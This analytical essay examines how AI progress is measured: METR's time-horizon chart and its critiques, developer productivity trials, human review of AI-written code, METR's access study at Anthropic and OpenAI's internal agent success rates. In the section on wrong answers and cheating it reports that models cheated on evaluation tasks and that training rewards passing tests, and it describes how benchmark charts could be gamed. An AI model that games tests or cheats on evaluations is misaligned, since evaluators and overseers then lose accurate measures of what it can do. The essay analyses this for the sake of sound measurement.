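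Repeated runs help separate the two explanations. If tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, an agent that succeeds once at a task will probably succeed at it again, and these differences alone will flatten the horizon curve. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that the hazard falls during a task. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the results pointed to a rising hazard, as one would expect if early mistakes cause later ones. But this did not hold for any of the ten strongest models in the enlarged suite when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times.

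The positive result could arise because errors compound or because tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to run agents on the same task at several lengths. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, although Zhao checked the proofs. The negative point is more reliable because it follows from well-known results in survival analysis.

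This matters to an organisation that wants an agent to run for a day with very few failures. If errors compound, checking the agent's work at short intervals would help a lot. If some tasks are beyond the agent, checking would not make it succeed at them, and the organisation would do better to learn which tasks not to give it. The organisation can't tell from METR's chart which situation it is in.

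The variation between tasks of the same length also affects the 80% horizon. An agent that has an 80% chance on a typical two-hour task can have a lower chance on a two-hour task picked at random, because some of those are much too hard for it. Allowing for this, Moss concluded that 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. A statistician who does some work for METR replied under Moss's post that the approach was right, but that his own version gave 80% horizons for recent models about twice as long as METR's.

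People are also less reliable on longer tasks, so a fixed 50% success rate may be the wrong standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI model is at least as reliable as METR's contractors. By that measure, the horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

This is the best argument that METR's slope is too low, but the measure is fragile. It depends on where two fitted curves cross:

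log2(*t*) = (α for AI − α for people) / (β for AI − β for people)

As the two slopes get closer, the denominator approaches zero and the horizon approaches infinity. The human slope is also unreliable, because METR's contractors often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length. In a later discussion, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the measure's inventor accepted that the horizons depend heavily on the human data. He added that a stronger human baseline would move the estimated arrival of human-level horizons only from early to late 2026.

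### The case against the chart

In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the forum user shash42 objected that METR has very few tasks at the lengths that matter. A developer could therefore, intentionally or not, move its model far up the chart by improving it on a small number of tasks.

Most of the tasks in METR's enlarged suite are private, but 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks are public. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from leaving out RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of the RE-Bench tasks, which Opus 4.5 had never completed successfully.

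Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the scores are legitimate, because Opus 4.6 is particularly good at making something run faster or score higher. If so, a few tasks of one kind added almost five hours to the model's horizon without anyone gaming the tests. METR accepts the underlying point and calls the selection of tasks the most important source of uncertainty. Lee quotes David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

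A reply under shash42's post pointed out that many different curves still produce an exponential trend. That is a fair defence of the slope, which is based on many models and tasks, but it doesn't help anyone who has to decide about one new model.

Witkin goes further and argues that the chart is almost useless for judging whether AI will replace workers or become dangerous. He objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and he cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. None of the tasks involve other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and very few punish mistakes. An agent that breaks something in a test environment can usually try again, which may not be possible for an engineer who deletes a customer's records.

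METR can cite similar rates of improvement on its messier tasks and on benchmarks in other fields. The 2023 to 2025 trend that Kwa and colleagues calculated without the very short SWAA tasks also agreed with the trend since 2019, so the growth does not depend on the simplest tasks.

Witkin responded to the comparison across fields in a comment at Transformer, which had published his article. He said the other benchmarks have the same faults: annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are just as unrealistic, and AI companies train hard for all of them. This is a good objection to treating the benchmarks as independent confirmation. It is a weaker objection to the comparison of messy and tidy tasks, although METR used programs to score even its messiest tasks.

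Witkin's conclusion is too strong. Unrealistic tasks can still show that one model is better than another and that models are improving quickly at something close to programming, though they can't show how many hours of real work an agent could replace. METR has since added more open-ended tasks, and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who works on AI evaluation, called this a welcome change, according to Newsroom America.

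In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (August 2026), Gregory Lewis made the more basic objection that scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. If four models have horizons of one, two, four and eight hours, progress appears to be speeding up on an axis of hours and steady on an axis of doublings. Both axes give the same ranking, and the test results can't be used to determine which axis is right.

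METR responds that human working time, unlike a percentage score, means something outside the test. This is an advantage, but Lewis is right about the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where a large gain in minutes reflects only a small gain in ability. A policymaker can avoid part of the problem by asking whether a model can do particular dangerous tasks, instead of how far it has moved along a scale.

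### Wrong answers, leaked problems and cheating

All the re-analyses above assume that recorded successes are real. In SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, models try to fix real problems in open-source programs, and automated tests score the repairs. SWE-bench Pro uses harder problems of the same kind. OpenAI audited both in 2026 and found tests that reject correct answers and leaked problems that models can encounter during training.

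Tests that reject correct solutions lower a model's score, while memorised answers raise it. If 10% of a benchmark's problems have tests that reject every correct solution except the original programmer's, a model that hasn't seen the answers can score at most about 90%. A model that scores 95% has probably seen some of them. A score of 85% may look plausible and still include a few memorised answers and exclude a few correct ones that the tests rejected.

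Each fault also affects the trend in scores differently. Leaks tend to raise later scores, because problems and their solutions spread across the internet and into training data. Tests that reject correct answers have little effect while models fail most problems anyway, but they flatten the trend once models can solve nearly everything else. Tests can also accept code that the program's maintainers would reject, and studying this requires human reviewers.

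Cheating had a larger effect than any of the statistical choices. An evaluator can count a run in which the model cheated as a failure, leave it out or count it as a success. Counting such runs as failures gives a lower horizon than counting them as successes. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored these runs. The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

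The two higher values, 71 and 270 hours, are also far longer than any task in the 228-task suite. They show that the model rarely failed under that way of scoring, but they are very little evidence of what it could do on tasks of that length.

The best way to score cheating depends on the purpose of the measurement. An employer should count it as failure, because the work did not get done. For an evaluator of dangerous abilities, this could understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to do the task properly. Leaving out the runs with cheating could overstate its ability if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't do, because this removes many of its likely failures. METR was right to publish all three values, but a rule that sets a limit in hours would have to specify which one to use.

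### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

An error changes the slope of the trend only if it grows or shrinks with task length, or if it affects newer models more than older ones. Otherwise it changes only the level.

| Error | Effect on the level | Effect on the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors faster or slower than the intended professional | a factor of 2.3 either way | none |
| Failed human attempts left out | horizons too short; including them adds 28–47% | small |
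| Stronger people timed on harder tasks | newest horizons too short | growth too slow, by an unknown amount |
| Random errors in the longest human times | best models' horizons too long; correcting for the errors lowers them by perhaps 30% | growth slightly too fast |
| Logistic curve | recent 50% horizons probably too long; other curves lower them by up to 35% | growth slightly too fast |
| Flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes | horizons in that range misleading | growth too fast while models cross it |
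| Leaked problems | scores too high | usually too steep |
| Tests that reject correct answers | scores too low | too flat near saturation |
| Cheating counted as success | up to 24 times or more for one model | too steep if newer models cheat more |
| Unrealistic tasks | horizons too long for real work | in dispute |

The last row is disputed because Naam argues, based on company records, that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. If he is right, the trend overstates how fast AI is becoming useful as well as how useful it already is.

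When a policymaker wants to predict the date models will reach a certain horizon, an error in the level shifts that date by a fixed amount. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months if the horizon doubles every four months. An error in the slope grows with each doubling. If the doubling time is wrong by 10%, the date is off by less than two months after four doublings and by about five months after 12 doublings, or four years. Over the next year or two, mistakes about how long the tasks take people therefore matter more than the small changes in slope that most of the re-analyses found. The bias that ErnestScribbler could not test may be an exception, because nobody outside METR knows how large it is.

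## Experiments with developers and human review of AI work

An AI agent can pass a benchmark's automatic tests with work that nobody would use. To measure how useful AI is in practice, researchers have timed programmers with and without it, asked people to review AI-written code that passes automatic tests, and estimated how much work teams complete. The results are patchier than the time-horizon trend, partly because many programmers now like AI so much that they won't work without it.

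### The 2025 trial

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised controlled trial of AI tools with 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code is public. The developers chose and completed 246 tasks in projects they already knew well, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer described a task in advance, and METR then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on it. If the developers had chosen, they would probably have used AI on the tasks that suited it best, and METR could not have known whether any time saved came from the tools or from the choice of tasks.

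According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and after the study they thought it had cut it by 20%. The size of the slowdown is quite uncertain, but both estimates were far outside the confidence interval.

METR called the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting, and it is poor evidence about the tools people use now. But it is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them.

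The slowdown may be compatible with the horizon of around 50 minutes that METR had measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR bases its horizons on contractors who are new to the code. Maintainers are much faster, and might need only 3 to 10 minutes for a task that takes a contractor 50. Writing instructions for an AI, waiting for it and checking its answer could easily take longer than that.

### Developers who would not work without AI

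METR began a larger study in August 2025, with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, including some smaller and less mature ones. The study covered more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February but warned that they were an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
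|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original developers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Newly recruited developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the raw figures are consistent with AI making no difference. But METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than the estimates, because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

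More developers than before refused to join a study that required them to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

A study can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers leave out even a few of the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts the total by about half, from 38 hours to about 19. If the developer keeps the long task out of the study, the measured saving is only 5%.

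The bias in METR's data is probably less extreme. By one estimate, AI saved about 12% of the time on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten a lot, compared with 6% across the sample. This suggests that developers could partly predict which tasks AI would help with, even if they overestimated how much. METR also notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to have been affected. But the missing developers include some of the heaviest users of AI, who may be the most similar to staff at AI companies.

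METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Developers can also refuse to give up AI for reasons other than speed. One of the original developers hesitated to return because they liked using it so much, and another participant compared working by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Such remarks are stronger evidence of how much people value the tools than of how many hours the tools save.

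This makes it hard to know how confident to be that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest a "material acceleration". The detailed update calls a speed-up likely but treats the data as only very weak evidence of its size. It also bases its view that AI had become more helpful since early 2025 partly on conversations with participants, and the first trial showed that participants can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. A speed-up is therefore plausible, but the new data can't provide a reliable estimate of its size for a forecast of AI research.

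Some of the study's other problems could bias the result either way. Developers said the quality of their finished work sometimes differed with and without AI, for instance in the amount of documentation or the number of tests. The time saved would understate AI's benefit if they used it to write better tests, and overstate it if they used it to write sloppier code. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one completed none of those tasks.

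Even timing the work became difficult, because a developer could give a task to an agent and do something unrelated while waiting. If the agent runs for an hour and needs ten minutes of attention, one developer might record an hour and another ten minutes for the same work.

### A trial in which everyone uses AI

METR considered several ways around these problems. It could pay more for short, intense experiments, which might persuade more people to follow the rules. It could also assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would give them less reason to hold back particular tasks. But people who depend on AI would be even less likely to sign up, and the study would be worse at detecting small effects.

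METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot that compared two AI models, so no participant had to work without AI. Researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model (training an existing model further for a particular purpose). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast.

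Because the researchers set the task, participants could not hold back tasks that suited AI best. However, the experiment compared two AI models and did not measure how long the job would take by hand. If Opus 4.6 already saved people a lot of time, the total benefit of Fable 5 over working by hand would be much larger than 1.8 times.

The choice of task probably matters a lot. Making a script run faster is easy to check, and METR had already found that Opus 4.6 was unusually good at this sort of optimisation. A result from one such task may not apply to designing experiments or deciding which ones to run. The pilot also appeared as a research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its full research posts.

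The 1.8 figure measures the speed-up in human working time, so a whole research project that also involves waiting would speed up by less. If half of a twenty-day project is spent waiting for training runs, cutting the human work from ten days to 5.6 reduces the total to 15.6 days, a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

### Code that passes its tests but fails review

When programmers want to change a shared program, they usually submit a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the program. Automated tests can check whether the new code gives the right results in the cases someone thought to test. The maintainer also has to judge whether other people will understand the code, whether it has adequate tests and documentation, and whether it will cause problems later.

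METR ran an agent on a small set of the real tasks from its 2025 trial and then had people review the results. METR reports that the agent's code often passed all the test cases but very rarely passed the manual review. In a March 2026 note, METR found that maintainers would not merge many of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench.

This should make anyone wary of reading a benchmark score as the share of a programmer's work that AI can do. METR similarly warns on its time-horizon page that agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole than when a program scores it.

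A rejected change can still be useful if it needs only small repairs. Maintainers also reject some code written by people, so a fair comparison would have them review human and AI changes without knowing which is which. Otherwise it is hard to tell how many rejections come from faults peculiar to AI and how many from strict or inconsistent reviewers.

Whether an agent saves a maintainer time depends on how long its work takes to check, compared with how long the task would take by hand. Suppose half of an agent's changes are good enough to merge, checking each one takes 15 minutes, and the maintainer redoes the rejected ones from scratch. At this success rate, the average time for tasks that take an hour by hand falls to 45 minutes (15 minutes of checking plus half of an hour), but for tasks that take 20 minutes by hand, it rises to 25.

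Making the agent's work easier to check would therefore help even if its code got no better, and so would knowing in advance which tasks it is likely to fail. Test-based scores measure neither, which is one reason large benchmark gains may have small effects on working time for a while and much bigger ones later.

Reviews can also help show whether benchmark scores overstate how fast AI is improving. If maintainers accept about the same share of test-passing changes each year, useful work grows in line with the scores, but from a lower level. However, training often rewards passing tests, so pass rates could improve faster than the qualities that only a reviewer notices. One round of reviews is good evidence of a gap between passing tests and being accepted at that time, but not of whether the gap is widening. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the reviews on successive models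 with similar tasks and reviewers.

### Why more code need not mean more products

Researchers can also measure how much programmers produce without running an experiment. This lets them include the enthusiasts who would refuse to join a trial, and it is much cheaper to repeat every few months.

Epoch AI analysed the work of 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It asked language models to estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2025, the estimates totalled more than 24 hours for 2% of contributor-days (one contributor's work on one day). A year later, the share was 8%.

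No engineer can do more than 24 hours of unaided work in a day, so if the estimates are roughly right, AI was probably helping a lot on days when they exceeded 24 hours. The analysis also counts only merged changes, which excludes code that passes its tests but that nobody accepts. But the estimates come from language models rather than people who did the work, and even in 2026 they were at or below 24 hours on 92% of days.

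Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. For example, an engineer might use AI to make a tool that would take 30 hours by hand and that nobody would have made otherwise. The tool may be worth having, but the engineer has not saved 30 hours. Developers in METR's second trial similarly said they had started choosing different tasks that suited AI.

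These programmers are also unusual because they build a coding agent for a living. The growth is consistent with AI helping them more, but without random assignment, changes in the project or in how the team divides its work could account for some of it.

Counts of activity are even harder to interpret. METR mentioned in February that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 4% of commits on GitHub, a large site where programmers store and share code. A commit is a saved set of changes, which can range from a corrected spelling mistake to a new feature. The 4% figure shows that people were using the agent widely, but they might have written many of those changes without it, and others might never have reached a user.

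The amount of code can grow much faster than the number of finished products because writing code is only part of the job. A team might spend 100 hours on each product, with 30 spent writing code and 70 spent deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to users. AI then makes the team three times as fast at writing code. If it writes the same amount of code per product, each product takes 80 hours, and the team can release 25% more products. If it still spends 30 hours per product writing code, it produces three times as much code per product but releases no more products than before.

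The second team's extra code might give its products more features or fewer faults. But reviewing three times as much code would probably take longer, and the team would then release fewer products unless it also sped up reviewing or did less of it.

In AI research, the number of finished products is also an imperfect measure. Researchers throw away most experiments, and a hundred cheap failures may lead to one good idea. A company could therefore speed up its research a lot without releasing models more often. Measuring how long researchers take to reach a result of a given quality would be more useful, although someone would have to judge the quality.

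### Tasks that need expert judgment

METR's two judgment tasks from November 2026, in which models designed AI evaluations and scored philosophical arguments, have this difficulty. The full title of the report by Kinniment and colleagues says that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure".

METR's verdicts on the first task, designing evaluations, seem to conflict. Its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but Newsroom America also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing them. Models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

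Both can be true if the bar is lower than what METR would want to use. A design might meet a minimum standard but test something METR already knows how to test, or need so much correction that starting again would be quicker. On this reading, "borderline useful" would be too generous a summary. The ratings show real improvement over the year, but not that METR could hand this part of its work to a model.

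Someone deciding whether to rely on AI to design evaluations today should go by the fact that none of the designs were useful. Someone looking for early warning should pay more attention to the ratings, because the number of useful designs can stay at zero for years while the designs steadily improve, and could then rise quickly once they are good enough to use. A benchmark on which models score zero is as bad at showing progress as a saturated one.

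In September, METR (2026) used five tasks to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. One was a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and another used a dataset of conceptual arguments with ratings. The argument task tests another ability that coding benchmarks leave out. AI researchers often have to judge arguments about unfamiliar questions before they have an experiment to test them, and the quality of these arguments can't be measured by timing, as performance in the training contest can.

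Using human ratings as the standard for a good answer also makes it difficult to measure a model that is better than the raters. If the model disagrees with them, it may have made a mistake or noticed something they missed. This matters little while models are clearly behind people, as they were in November, but it would matter more as they caught up.

Matt Putz, a contributor to the METR report, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. I think he is probably right, if only because expert review takes so much time. A program can score thousands of runs overnight, but an expert may need hours to judge one evaluation design, and METR would want several experts in case they disagree. It would also have to keep their standards the same from year to year so that changes in the raters aren't mistaken for changes in AI skill.

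### Which evidence to use

A trial is the best way to find out whether AI makes people work faster, but the result applies only to the people and tasks in the trial. Reviews show how much of an agent's work people would accept, but not how much time it saves unless someone also times the checking and repairs. Output counts can follow a whole workforce over time and pick up changes that a small trial would miss, though they don't show what people would have done without AI.

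A government could combine experiments with human review to measure how much AI speeds up research at a frontier company. The company could randomly assign researchers to its newest model or an older one, much as METR did in its pilot, and have outside experts judge the results without knowing which model each researcher had used. Nobody would have to give up AI. The study would be expensive, and researchers assigned the older model might complain, but it would directly measure the effect on research, for which METR's coding tasks provide only indirect evidence.

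## Measurements from inside AI companies

AI companies have evidence that outside experiments cannot supply. Their logs record what happened when researchers gave agents real tasks, including vague or impossible ones. They can test models months before the public sees them. They also know how much computing power, staff time and data went into each model, which helps separate the effect of AI assistance from the effect of a bigger budget. But the companies decide what evidence to release, and they usually do the measuring as well.

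Anthropic and OpenAI released some of this evidence in late 2026. Anthropic let METR study its records but removed much of the resulting report before publication. OpenAI published figures it had calculated itself.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. Anthropic gave METR free model access, which METR used mostly for analysing data.

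According to the blogger Zvi, who quotes the report at length, METR got most of the data it asked Anthropic for, though the company withheld data in a few cases. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for each kind of training, records of how efficient training had become, headcount, the amount of code people wrote and what the company spent on running agents. It also interviewed about 15 key staff, though not on the most sensitive topics.

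The main measurement that METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Epoch's index combines 37 benchmarks into a single score, so that researchers can compare models across many tests. Anthropic's version probably draws on a larger set of internal benchmarks, as Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that ratio, an index that had been rising by 15 points a year would now rise by about 28.

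The unreleased models affected this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. Infobae explains that METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7 because METR included newer models. Someone with only the public models would therefore have seen less acceleration, and seen it later. But a few models at the end of a trend line can change its slope a lot.

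METR's overall judgement was less precise than the index result. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks.

Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny, although Rodriguez reports that almost all were near two. When METR included models from all developers, the result fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, in which case part of the acceleration is weak evidence about AI progress in general. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, so the comparison may understate its progress.

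The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4, using a different argument. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability, which is hard to distinguish from a steeper slope when there are only a few models on either side. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the index was never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic had not redacted. The economist Karthik Tadepalli then tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but became convinced it was right.

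Shlegeris may well be right, but his reply doesn't help anyone who has to judge from the public report. The evidence in that report supports a real acceleration at Anthropic, probably between 1.4 and 1.9 times, but is weaker support for a full doubling.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls that figure substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, of which AI accounts for about 0.7. Without AI, the company would then be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate.

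METR reached this conclusion partly by excluding other explanations. It was confident that training compute was not responsible. Anthropic's compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain an acceleration only if that growth had sped up. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped at the start, but according to Rodriguez, none of them can explain why the faster pace lasted. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

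The index began to rise faster at around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. This timing is only mild support for AI as the cause, since a fast-growing company changes many things in the same few months. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Those inputs include more than training compute, so the finding doesn't directly contradict METR. But if they explain much of the acceleration, attributing 80% of it to AI looks high.

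In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's 2025 trial of AI tools is another reason to distrust such self-reports.

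The amount of code produced is less subjective evidence. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), the first author of METR's original time-horizon paper, argued that under standard economic assumptions this increase means coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. The estimate is much lower than eight because coding is only part of a researcher's job. It also assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

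Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions still account for a small part of the speedup, with some signs that they will soon matter more. One researcher said the company was finding promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which of them worked. In that example, people supply the ideas and Claude reduces the effort of testing them.

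Anthropic has tried to measure autonomy more directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own Claude models to rate Claude's contribution.

The ratings could be wrong even if the models have no bias in their own favour. Suppose a researcher thinks of an experiment over lunch and types two sentences to Claude, which then works for six hours. The log omits the researcher's thinking, so Claude appears to have done nearly everything. Human raters could check a random sample of the ratings, ideally after talking to the people involved. Doing a quarter of the work also doesn't necessarily mean contributing a quarter of the progress, because one good decision about a training run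 can matter more than a hundred routine experiments.

### What outsiders must take on trust

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. The published version includes a table of the kinds of evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

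Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The safety argument is reasonable, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell which motive explains each redaction.

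Outsiders can partly check the acceleration in benchmark scores with public models. They have to trust METR on the unreleased models' scores, most of the reasoning behind the 80% and the absence of bottlenecks. Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis too. METR says the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

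METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic before, which is a reason to give its verdict real weight. On the same day as this study, it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. But METR's team was small and its members did not fully agree, so a second team with the same access would add a lot, even if it could publish no more than METR did.

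### Success rates on real tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has measured how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. In its September report, OpenAI said that an AI classifier examined agent sessions and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. A person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

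In the November report, OpenAI estimated that the success rate of agents working on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates varied widely by kind of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives two of these rates, which OpenAI's own summary leaves out.

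| Kind of work | Agents succeed on their own | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | OpenAI |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | *ИИ-агенты OpenAI* |
| Launching training runs | 35% | OpenAI |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% | *ИИ-агенты OpenAI* |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% | OpenAI |

Agents did well at reporting on things that already existed and badly at building things that other people's work would depend on. The broader categories in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* show a similar pattern, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

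With differences this large, the average can rise even if the agents don't improve. For example, if researchers used agents only for monitoring, with a 79% success rate, and for writing code to run finished models, with a 25% success rate, increasing monitoring from 10% to 40% of the tasks would raise the average from 30% to 47%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Such a change could also have hidden progress, if people began to trust agents with harder work of the same length.

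OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Staff who worked on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all of them. Some who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage, said they had developed ideas together with Codex, and one said Codex had contributed important ones. They also thought they were still better than AI at choosing which ideas to pursue, though one had no confidence that this would last.

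OpenAI asked 101 researchers how much of their team's staff they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. When a separate question asked about their team's computing power, the median was 30%. These answers show that the researchers value the agents highly, but both questions were hypothetical.

### Three hours or a working week

OpenAI's agents succeeded at slightly under half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours, so the task length at which they succeed half the time is roughly three hours. According to press reports, the same figure for the best models on METR's tests is about 40 hours, or a working week, which is about 13 times as long.

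Neither number is exact. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses through OpenAI's two October rates, taking about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges, puts the 50% point at 2.2 hours and widens the gap to 18 times. The 40 hours is the upper end of an estimate Naam cites from Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's index to put the most capable models at 30 to 40 hours.

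The two measurements also differ in ways that could account for much of the gap.

| | METR's tests | OpenAI's records | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | contractors who are new to the code | estimates, possibly for people who know the code | probably widens it |
| Instructions | complete, for tasks known to be possible | sometimes vague or impossible to carry out | widens it |
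| Judge of success | mostly a program | an AI classifier | unclear |
| Choice of tasks | a fixed set | whatever researchers delegate | unclear |
| Model | one model, set up to do its best | whichever agents researchers were using | probably widens it |

The first difference could be the most important. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on its own software as people who knew the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the code, three hours of that person's time might be 15 to 54 hours of a contractor's, a range that includes the 40 hours. If they assume a newcomer, the gap is real and needs another explanation. OpenAI describes the estimate only as the time a human would take.

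### Naam's case against the benchmark charts

Naam thinks the gap is much too large to explain in this way. He uses an 80% success rate, which is closer to what someone needs before handing over work. At that rate, he puts the task length at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, which published a similar chart when it announced its Gemini Argon model. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Even so, estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam accepts that experts might be up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors, but the benchmark estimates would still be three or four times as long as the companies' figures.

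He adds that exponential growth would soon make up for any fixed gap, since even a factor of 100 is only about seven doublings. His more serious claim is therefore that the gap is growing. He says OpenAI's task length at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, the benchmark charts overstate both what agents can do at work and how fast they are improving.

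The growth claim depends heavily on the success rate one chooses. In October, OpenAI's agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours (35%) than they had done in March on tasks half as long (23%). At that level of success, task length had more than doubled in seven months. The same kind of curve as above, fitted separately to the March and October rates, gives these estimates:

| | March | October | Doubling time |
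|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |

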